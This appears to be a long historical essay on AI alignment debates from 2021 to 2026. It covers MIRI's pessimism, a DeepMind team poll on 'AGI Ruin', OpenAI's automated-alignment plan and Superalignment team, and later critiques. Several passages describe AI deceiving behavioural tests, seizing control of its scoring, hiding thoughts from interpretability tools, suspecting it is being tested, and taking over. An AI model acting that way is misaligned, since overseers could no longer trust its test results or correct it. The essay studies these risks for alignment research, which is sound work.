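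Some of his readers doubted that it was. One imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership all playing to their outs, and expected them to do a lot of random things at cross purposes. The same reader suspected that people liked the new phrase mainly because it was less depressing. Another argued that "dignity" had a practical use Ladish had missed. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, a person can't rank the plans by that chance, but may still see that one is more dignified than another. The commenter admitted that this works only if a person's sense of dignity reflects the odds more accurately than their direct guesses do.

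One reader wrote that seeing Yudkowsky's essay so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". The reader said it would not make them happier or more productive at reducing the risk, and they could not see how it would help anyone else. Another commenter expected the essay to cause some readers psychological harm, but not enough to mean that Yudkowsky should have kept his beliefs to himself.

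People also disagreed about how the essay would affect the cause's reputation. A commenter said their brother had decided not to worry about AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. Another replied that without Yudkowsky, far fewer people would have heard of the problem. A user called DPiepgrass thought there would probably be a period after the first AGI, or something close to it, when people were still alive and could still do alignment work. DPiepgrass feared that by then Yudkowsky's rhetoric would have made MIRI a laughing stock, just when its warnings were most needed.

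### Newcomers and careers

The best-documented case of the April essay changing someone's mind is that of a reader who posted as "P." P. said that the essay and a report on a different, seemingly unworkable alignment plan had shown that "we actually have no idea what to do". P. had finally decided to try to solve alignment, and encouraged everyone else to do the same. P. planned to spend four days that month thinking about the problem to see whether progress was possible. P. lived in Europe, knew of no organisations there that did this work, and expected it to remain a hobby.

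Several others reported something similar. A reader called Aditya had decided not to leave the problem to the experts. Another said the experience had led them to reorient their life "somewhat radically". The best-known report of the opposite effect came from Ladish, who said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. Ladish did not name the researcher and was unsure how large the effect was across the field.

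In 2021, Shimi had worried about newcomers. He said he repeatedly had to explain to stressed ones that they did not need to master decision theory or model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, before working on alignment. Under Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, a commenter complained that newcomers had learned to distrust their own ideas. If that was common, it was harmful even on Yudkowsky's view of the field, because he wanted more people with original ideas and thought almost nobody had them.

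The 2022 essays also reached people who had never met an alignment researcher. lc (2026), in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, recalls that young readers outside the San Francisco Bay Area had mostly known LessWrong as a place for people who liked Yudkowsky's earlier writing on rationality. They first saw all the arguments for doom in one place in 2022. lc thinks the essays mattered more to this group than older members of the community would expect.

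All of this evidence is anecdotal. Most of it is comments that people wrote, often within days of reading the essay, and nobody checked a year later who was still working on alignment. People who quietly gave up would be especially unlikely to post about it. The comments show that the pessimism moved some people towards the field and discouraged others, but not which group was larger.

### A poll at DeepMind

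The best numerical evidence of how working researchers received the arguments comes from DeepMind, the company that Yudkowsky repeatedly cast as the one that would destroy the world. Eight members of its alignment team rated the 43 arguments in *AGI Ruin*, from agree to disagree, and added anonymous comments. A team member who posts as Vika published the results on 12 August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. A later post, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), collects the team's writing on how AI might cause a catastrophe and what to do about it.

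The eight agreed most with some of Yudkowsky's central claims. They largely accepted that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that an AI trained to solve the problems people want solved will also be able to solve problems they don't want solved. They also largely accepted that training on a simple goal does not reliably produce a system with that goal, and that corrigibility does not come naturally to a mind that plans for results.

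They disagreed most with the claim that somebody must carry out a pivotal act. The team thought people had to end the period of acute danger, but rejected the assumption that a small group would do it in one sudden move. The table counts the ratings respondents gave with their written comments on six of the arguments, with "mostly agree" counted as agreement and "mostly disagree" as disagreement. The rows do not add up to eight because all eight respondents commented on only a few of the arguments.

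| Argument in *AGI Ruin* | Agree | Unclear | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing weak enough to be safe can be pivotal | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A pivotal act needs an AI that could kill everybody | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow AI is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| No output that people can check could save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A world that survives would have a plan by now | 0 | 1 | 1 |

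The agreement in the second row is weaker than it looks because all three people attached a condition, such as that "pivotal act" has to mean one powerful and discrete action, or that the aim has to be to stop any other AGI from ever existing. They accepted that Yudkowsky's conclusion follows from his definition, but several of their colleagues had already rejected the definition. One respondent would rather use an AGI to persuade people to adopt stronger restrictions, explain the risks of misalignment, work out better regulation, or speed up alignment relative to everything else. The last of these is AI-assisted alignment. The same person thought most of the world would support not building the most ambitious systems, so only the small group that wanted to build them was a worry.

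The three who thought narrow AI might be enough were not especially confident either. One said narrow AI could help people cooperate. The other two disagreed "more on principle", by which they meant that researchers ought to work out how to remove the danger with fairly narrow systems and had not yet done so.

Both written comments on checking rejected Yudkowsky's claim. One gave Christiano's reason, that checking work is easier than producing it, and the other objected again to the idea of a pivotal act. The team nevertheless listed this among its most controversial items, so some of the others must have been more sympathetic. Two people agreed with the related argument that nobody can judge an AGI's output in advance by its consequences. One agreed strongly, while the other thought people might be able to judge the reasoning behind the output, much as the guest in the 2021 chat had hoped.

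The respondents often accepted one of Yudkowsky's claims but doubted that it made the future as bleak as he thought. Four commented on his argument that seeing a dangerous plan inside one AI does not tell anyone how to build a safe one. All four mostly agreed but thought he understated the value of seeing the plan. One said that if interpretability conclusively revealed a prototype trying to kill people, the discussion inside AI companies and around the world would change dramatically. In Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind, the managers carry on after a warning, but that warning is speculative. The respondent was imagining a conclusive one, so the two may not have disagreed about what managers would do.

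The team recognised this problem with its poll and said it should have collected two scores for each argument, one for whether it was true and one for what it implied about the risk. The poll also didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe. One respondent noted that anyone with a lower estimate of doom more or less had to reject Yudkowsky's claim that too few people understood the danger. The results therefore don't show how many of the eight shared his odds. Bensinger's 2021 survey is better evidence on that, and it suggests that very few researchers did.

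Eight volunteers from one company are also a small and unusual sample. Some of them rated one-sentence summaries of the arguments rather than the originals, although all had read the originals at some point. Vika shared a template, hoping other groups would repeat the exercise. A few people asked for it, but none seems to have run the exercise again.

The poll is more informative about what divided the team. One question was whether AI would become useful for alignment and cooperation before or after it became capable of advanced deception. Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky had split on nearly the same question. In a later follow-up, Vika judged that deception seemed to be lagging a bit behind usefulness so far, but said this could change. Vika had also become somewhat more hopeful about international cooperation.

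The follow-up contains the closest thing to evidence that Yudkowsky's list influenced research choices. In 2022 the team had drawn up possible implications for its work, including limits on how far AI systems pursue results at any cost, better monitoring of what models can do, and tests of whether training teaches models to hide their thoughts from interpretability tools. Vika reported that the team was now working on basically all of them. But some of this work was already under way when the poll took place, and a team like this one might well have taken up the rest without Yudkowsky.

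### Later objections and a retrospective

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, criticised the arguments more directly in March 2023, in response to Yudkowsky's appearance on the Bankless podcast. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who want many other things. Pope objected that evolution only shaped the genes that set up a brain, and that people acquire most of their values by learning during their lives. He argued that developers train an AI's behaviour directly and choose the data it learns from, so evolution's failure is a poor guide to whether they will fail. He also thought that training on human data confines AI to a small part of the space of possible minds.

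On LessWrong, some readers thought Yudkowsky should answer Pope at length, and one accused him of confirmation bias for ignoring contrary evidence. Another replied that Yudkowsky had already argued at length with Christiano, Ngo and Rohin Shah, and couldn't expect to learn much from one more critic. Avoiding another long exchange is a reasonable way to save time, but it didn't help people who had found the earlier ones inconclusive.

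Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, holds a position between Pope's and Yudkowsky's. He told Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI ends up with catastrophically different goals by default. There are many arguments that it could, and Shah considers the possibility plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it. Someone can hold this view and still devote a career to the problem, so the number of people working on alignment is weak evidence of how many accept MIRI's odds.

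In April 2026 lc, who is not an alignment researcher, compared *AGI Ruin* item by item with the AI systems that people had since built. lc still agreed with most of the list, but came away with a much lower opinion of Yudkowsky's reasoning and thought that four years of progress had better matched Christiano's predictions. lc's main complaint was that the arguments depended mostly on undefined phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution". Yudkowsky writes, for example, that moving from a less intelligent system to a highly intelligent one is a drastic shift. lc answered, much as Christiano had, that developers only have to get safely from each model to the next.

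A commenter objected that gradual gains in ability can still produce a sudden jump in danger. Suppose an AI's ability starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, and the danger stays at zero until ability passes zero. For fifty months each model looks as harmless as the last and the developers' safety methods appear to work. Then an ordinary upgrade produces a system that can fool its testers. If this is right, a calm record up to 2026 is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than lc took it to be.

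lc also judged one of the claims that DeepMind's team had found most convincing to be wrong in practice. Yudkowsky had argued that ability spreads readily from wanted tasks to unwanted ones, as with red and blue cars. By 2026 companies were spending billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular skills, and lc observed that models improved much faster at those skills than at anything else. Developers could therefore train a model specifically to catch cheating or to review other models' transcripts.

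Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the same facts favoured Yudkowsky. Companies had been most successful at training AI in software engineering and AI research, which were among the skills he least wanted it to have, and nobody knew how to make a model good at the conceptual side of alignment. Another commenter replied that automated safety research already had stronger published results than automated capabilities research, and cited the weak-to-strong experiment by Anthropic's agents. Habryka's side did not consider such work central to aligning a superintelligence. More than four years after the quarrel under the transcript, people still disagreed about whether experiments on current models address the real problem.

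Some readers thought lc had been too generous to Yudkowsky's critics. lc originally wrote that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who predicted the course of AI quite precisely, but later reworded the sentence. One commenter had replied that this was "basically just Paul", meaning Paul Christiano. Christiano had made mistakes too. He had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he had recently put only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Another commenter said that several people had shared Christiano's predictions at the time, and remembered rejecting the idea of an AI that improves itself within days or months before anything comparable exists. This person said that deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to worse forecasts.

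lc's other charge was that Yudkowsky was regularly the only party to these debates who made no testable predictions. A reader found one. In September 2022 he had set up a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet against it and pushed the price down to 25%.

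## MIRI's answers to the laboratories' plans, and the strategies that followed

In the summer of 2022, the debate shifted from the field in general to particular plans. In July, Soares explained why he expected nearly every plan he knew of to miss the main difficulty. In August, OpenAI published a plan that relied on AI help more openly than any he had criticised.

### Soares on plans that lean on AI

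In MIRI's July post, which he wrote with some help from Bensinger, Soares considered whether each of a dozen or so approaches would survive what he called the "sharp left turn". At that point, he expected, an AI's abilities would start to work in all sorts of situations it had never trained on, but whatever had kept it aligned would not. He compared this to people inventing birth control although evolution had selected them for having children. Most of the post consists of imagined conversations with other researchers, and Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood them in important ways.

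One imagined researcher, based on Owen Cotton-Barratt, hopes to train AI to be truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is planning to deceive them and how to fix the problem. Soares answered that nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI aimed at any chosen goal. He thought people could not even build one that reliably made as much diamond as possible, even though diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Truth is harder to define, because developers would have to settle which ways of putting an AI's unfamiliar ideas into human words count as manipulation. A researcher who had co-written the work on truthfulness replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve this part of the problem.

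Another approach, eliciting latent knowledge, trains a second system alongside the first to report what the first one knows. If the first started to contemplate deception, the second would reveal it and developers would train the tendency away. Soares expected this to fail at the sharp left turn. Humanity's sudden gains in technology accumulated in its culture, not its genes, and an AI's gains might likewise come from something other than gradient descent, so further training could not easily correct them. The second system might also be unable to interpret the first one's new concepts. If it did keep up, it would have gone through a sharp left turn too, and developers would need a way to keep its reports honest.

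Eric Drexler proposed splitting AI into separate services, none of which would pursue goals in the wider world. Soares expected that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. He also thought that somebody else's AI, which had not been split up, would get out of control and end the world before people using the services could prevent it.

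All three objections depend on the turn. They do not rule out help before it, because an assistant that is honest only while it is fairly weak could still help people find a method that holds later. Soares suspected that, at least for reading an alien mind, humanity would first get the necessary ability from systems that had already taken the turn. He gave no way to measure how close to the turn a useful assistant would be.

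In a footnote he counted at least nine approaches that seemed to him to assume the main problem away or avoid it. He also counted about three, all supported by MIRI, that attacked part of it directly, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded far more than he expected. He was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many there were.

Soares called the problem normally hard, rather than extraordinarily hard, but badly neglected, and forecast "death by problem not assailed". If two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches of the right kind, he would have started to think the odds were in humanity's favour. To illustrate with invented figures, a hundred independent approaches that each have a 1% chance of working give a 63% chance that at least one works. He also guessed that the theoretical research MIRI supported would take about a century at the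 pace of the previous decade. A large new supply of researchers would help a great deal with both the neglect and the slow pace, and OpenAI proposed to create one with AI.

### OpenAI's plan

On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. They wanted instead to build and align a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and thought they could probably do this without fundamentally new ideas.

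They would start with human feedback, which OpenAI already used on its products. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, to those of an ordinary model a hundred times as large. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions, and some customers found it less creative. Leike and his colleagues did not expect the method to be enough for AGI, because it depends on people being able to judge the answers.

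The company was also training models to help people judge work on harder tasks. One model wrote chapter summaries, so that a person could assess a summary of a book without reading the book. Another wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped when the flawed summaries came from people who had deliberately made them look plausible.

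Finally, AI would take over the research itself. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work, until they could hand over almost all the thinking that alignment requires. OpenAI expected this to be manageable, partly because it considered reviewing research easier than producing it. It also argued that the AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, which should make it easier to align than a general-purpose system. It added that language models had learned a lot about human values from their training text, and that without further training they did not pursue goals of their own.

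OpenAI also published a list of the plan's weaknesses. One was that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the company would get little help from them. Yudkowsky had told Ngo nearly the same thing eleven months earlier, but he considered it the likely outcome, while OpenAI treated it as a possibility to keep in mind. OpenAI also listed the possibility of a major discontinuity (Soares's sharp left turn would be an example), after which most of what it had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. The company also admitted that it was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, which is how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs.

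### The challenge of December 2022

MIRI's leaders replied by praising OpenAI for publishing its plan. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Bensinger (2022) wrote up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast and Soares endorsed. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which they described as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was. A written plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and see when new information overturns them.

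They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, leaving out sensitive details if necessary. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a secret plan, good or bad. Soares guessed that people inside the companies had different plans and had never agreed on one. Bensinger had not shown either company a draft and hoped the impression was completely wrong. A later comment links to statements from both companies, DeepMind's dated March 2023, but nothing in the discussion shows that the challenge prompted them.

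Yudkowsky and Soares also challenged readers to publish critiques of OpenAI's plan. The two were thinking of writing their own, and hoped that others would publish first and make it unnecessary. They wanted to find out whether the field still needed MIRI to point out its mistakes, so they asked anyone who used an argument heard from someone at MIRI to say so.

*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, one of the responses, took about a week to write. Another reader spent two hours on thirteen numbered points (one deleted at random, as a warning against treating such lists as complete) and said that three were more or less copied from MIRI. This reader objected most to learning by trial and error, and thought OpenAI must be assuming either that the plan would almost certainly work or that any failure would give clear warning. The reader also complained that OpenAI had described no way of noticing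 if its assumptions were false, and said the company should publish predictions, check them, and have a procedure for changing course. The reader called the proposal a "meta-plan" because it amounted to building an AI to make people smarter and then trying again.

A different reader argued against selecting models by their behaviour, because a model capable enough to detect the selection will behave well whatever its goals are. Suppose one candidate in ten is aligned, and aligned candidates always pass a behavioural test. If misaligned candidates pass half the time, a candidate that passes has an 18% chance of being aligned. If misaligned candidates always pass too, the chance stays at 10% however many such tests developers run.

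The argument applies only to models that can keep up the pretence. One commenter who had talked to language-model researchers thought OpenAI expected a few years in which models would be as useful as a graduate student but no more deceptive than GPT-3, which hardly deceived. The later record is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 could do alignment research, but it could also suspect that it was being tested without saying so. Such suspicion falls far short of plotting, but a model must be capable of it to pass a test dishonestly.

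A MIRI staff member who was asked about the organization's own plan for solving alignment answered that it did not currently have one. MIRI was funding any idea that had "even a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, and would put everything into one that looked significantly better. The same person recommended that companies building AGI choose the pivotal act that would be easiest to align. Another commenter thought this was terrible advice, because such acts require very good judgement and, in the commenter's view, people who advance AI capabilities had already shown bad judgement.

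### Leike's defence

Leike thanked the critics in the comments and pointed them to his longer argument, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), though he did not expect it to persuade most of them. He began by arguing that a few years earlier, the path to AGI had seemed to run through agents trained from scratch to win games, which would learn almost nothing about what people value. Language models had already learned a great deal about human values, he wrote, and were surprisingly easy to train to behave better.

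His team had also compared the flaws a model could recognise in its own answers with the flaws it pointed out when asked. A large gap would mean that models can recognise problems they don't report. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink in larger models, which worried him. He was careful not to claim too much from this, because no system was yet smarter than people. He wrote that failing at this easy version of the problem would be a bad sign for the hard one, but that succeeding would not guarantee success at the hard one.

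Much of his case rested on how little the first automated researcher would need. It would not have to run arbitrary code, remember anything between tasks or pursue goals over long periods, and it could be worse than people at most things. It also would not have to compete in a market with products built with less care, so developers could accept a method that made it safer but more expensive.

Anthropic's automated researchers of 2026 had few of these limits. Leike had said only that a helper could work without such freedoms, and he warned that the safeguards would merely add to the margin of safety for a while. Developers gave up part of that margin because agents do more research when they have those freedoms.

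Leike attributed one objection to MIRI by name. He said MIRI's researchers believe that good alignment work requires creative planning towards goals, and that an AI able to plan this way is already too dangerous to run. He replied that much weaker systems could clearly help with his team's kind of work, and that if he was right, OpenAI could show this with fairly ordinary models. His example of a safe and useful system was a theorem prover whose output a computer can check. Yudkowsky had made the same exception for mathematics, but denied that it had much to do with alignment.

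The 2026 experiments support Leike on the everyday work of alignment teams. But MIRI's leaders meant a different kind of work, so the two sides could disagree about whether the same result counted.

He had more trouble with the objection that automating alignment research is nearly the same as automating AI research in general, and he conceded most of it. In March 2022 he had already said that a system similar in design to his automated researcher would plausibly speed up AI progress more than alignment. His first answer in December was that others would automate AI research as soon as they could anyway. Jeffrey Ladish found an earlier version of this reply confusing in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, and Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it an argument for deep pessimism.

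Leike's second, better answer was that alignment was short of skilled people, and a company cannot quickly reassign people who are excited about something else. Once AI does the research, the company can move processors to alignment work whenever its safety methods look inadequate. He added that AI progress had come mostly from more computing power. By the figures he cited, the computing power used for AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, and the efficiency of algorithms every 16 months. Over 16 months, computing power would therefore grow 26-fold while research doubled efficiency, so automating research would speed up the smaller source of progress. He did not put much weight on this argument, since the trend might change.

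The second answer depends on managers choosing to move the processors. Leike thought they would want to, because everyone who builds AGI has an interest in it obeying them. Mowshowitz objected that the first company to build AGI gets most of the benefit but bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies.

### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to carry out the plan. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. They would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured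 by then for this work. Leike believed this was more than humanity had ever spent on alignment.

The team's programme had changed somewhat since 2022. The team now planned to use interpretability and robustness, the two neglected subjects, to check the first automated researcher. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them, and to study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise. Seven months earlier Leike had wanted to avoid relying on this kind of generalization at all, because people who stop evaluating an AI's work are "flying blind".

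Yudkowsky responded on Twitter by asking Leike how the team would tell if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike said it would measure progress on each part of the programme, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology developed. Mowshowitz thought that using an ordinary model to judge progress on superintelligence would be fatal, because methods that work on an ordinary model may not work on a superintelligence. Leike answered that the team was trying to align an automated researcher of about human level, and that its methods would have to start working on some earlier model.

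Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, described the plan as building AGI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. Leike replied that making a human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this sensible and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level and no more. In a comment to Mowshowitz, Leike argued that models were passing through the human range fairly slowly. He put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research.

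He also denied that the plan was circular. The first programmers to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, wrote a minimal one by hand and used it to build the next. Mowshowitz had compared a chain of AIs aligning one another to a game of telephone, in which errors pile up. Leike said that people need not pass anything down such a chain. If one model suggests a better training method, they can go back and apply it themselves. That removes the risk of faults passing from each model to the next, though people still have to recognise a good suggestion.

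Christiano agreed with most of Leike's high-level points, but noted that Leike counted as good news several things Christiano would have strongly expected to work, and left out the disappointments. Christiano was more worried than Leike about letting AI run experiments and scoring it on the results, since a capable enough system could get the best score by seizing control of the scoring. He still thought it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before a takeover became a serious risk.

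Others doubted OpenAI more than its plan. Oliver Habryka offered to bet that the team would end up doing only work with immediate commercial value. The promise of computing power was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's supply had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 1.25% of the total four years later.

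OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the team as having "collapsed". Its end had little to do with MIRI's theory, since the team did not build a dangerous automated researcher or discover that the task was impossible. Habryka's doubts about the company's priorities are closer to what happened, as is the weak point in Leike's own argument, which was its reliance on managers to allocate processors to alignment.

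### MIRI turns to governments

In his July 2022 post Soares also considered asking governments to regulate AI worldwide. He wrote that this "can't be done", though he endorsed attempts to prove him wrong and recommended practising on pandemic preparedness. Within about a year MIRI was trying to do it. In 2023 it adopted three aims: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, public communication in support of such an agreement, and some continuing research. Policy and communication were likely to take priority over research. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

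MIRI explained the change in early 2024, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated how long it would take for AGI to arrive, and the median answer was nine years.

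MIRI had also become somewhat more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless and his March 2023 article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, drew more reasonable reactions than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than anything else it knew of.

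By MIRI's own account, pessimism about alignment was one cause of the new strategy, but it can't explain the timing. The institute began to scale back its research in late 2020 and 2021, before most of the public statements of doom. Its leaders were already close to hopeless in April 2022 but did not turn to governments then. What changed in 2023 was that they had evidence that politicians and the public would listen. Much of that evidence came from a sudden advance in AI that anyone could try. Yudkowsky's warnings also contributed, since his article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week.

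The change also required an answer to Yudkowsky's question from 2021 about what a delay would be for if everyone died at the end of it. He and Soares now thought that people should use the time to enhance human minds, perhaps by running copies of them on computers, and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Like Leike's plan, this starts by making a better researcher, though the enhanced researchers would at least begin with human motives. One reader doubted that human motives would be enough, since even a kind person running on a computer for millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities could destroy everyone by accident.

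One member of MIRI's staff recorded a dissent from the change. They argued that research was the institute's real strength beyond the short term, and that in the next few years influencing decision-makers inside the laboratories would probably achieve more than seeking regulation.

At the end of 2024 MIRI said more starkly that its own research and the wider field's had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign.

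### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", is about how AI companies approach aligning superintelligence. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter covers how ready the companies are, what interpretability can contribute, and whether people can simply direct AI to solve the problem for them. The book's title implies that the answer to the last question is no while companies work as they do now.

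Several critics thought this was the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Will MacAskill complained that the authors skip from AI of roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He expected a period in between when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of models, and he thought recent developments had made sudden large leaps in intelligence look unlikely. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* quotes his criticism and disputes it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that the book's argument is not completely false but finds its confidence unjustified. In one of its hopeful stories, people create a reliably aligned successor to human researchers, which deals with the remaining problems.

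In another discussion of the book, a critic wrote that if the earlier AIs were well aligned and had good judgement, they would probably develop much better alignment methods, and called this the main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Somebody answered that Yudkowsky and Soares surely also believed that people who have solved alignment no longer have an alignment problem. The reply is a little unfair, because aligning a human-level researcher may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. But it does identify the point in dispute, which is whether anyone knows how to build the first aligned AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares could deny this and still accept everything the critic said about what such AIs would do.

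### What the laboratories plan now, and why

MIRI did not persuade the laboratories to give up AI-assisted alignment. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* calls the approach "alignment bootstrapping" and identifies it as central to the plans of both Google DeepMind (which calls it "amplified oversight") and Anthropic ("scalable oversight"). It also finds the approach in independent plans by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Carlsmith, who built his 2025 case on Leike's proposal, thought people had "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though he admitted that failure was unfortunately plausible. OpenAI's team ended, but work on its central idea continued at Anthropic, where Leike moved and helped to run the 2026 experiment with automated researchers.

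The pessimism does not seem to have produced this plan either. The introduction to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) traces Leike's work back through four years at DeepMind on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, which he began well before the September 2021 chat. Leike wrote in 2022 that he used to picture a complete solution to alignment, but changed his aim with the rise of language models. He also gave the shortage of researchers as a motive. His account mentions MIRI as a source of objections, which he answered without altering the plan.

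Its influence is easier to see in smaller things. Yudkowsky's questioning led Leike to say publicly how he would know if he was failing. The critics who took up the December challenge pressed OpenAI to state and test its assumptions, and some acknowledged learning their arguments from MIRI. Even here the evidence is thin, because OpenAI had listed its plan's worst weaknesses, including the one closest to Yudkowsky's view, more than three months before the challenge.

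As language models improved, Leike came to believe that an automated researcher was within reach, while MIRI concluded that time was running out for research of any kind. Both readings are reasonable, since a model that can do alignment research is also a sign that more dangerous models are near.

The writer who coined "alignment bootstrapping" worries less about whether the method can work than about whether companies will spend enough on it when the time comes. The best test so far is OpenAI's Superalignment project. OpenAI publicly set aside a fixed share of its computing power for the project to use over four years, but the team lasted less than a year.
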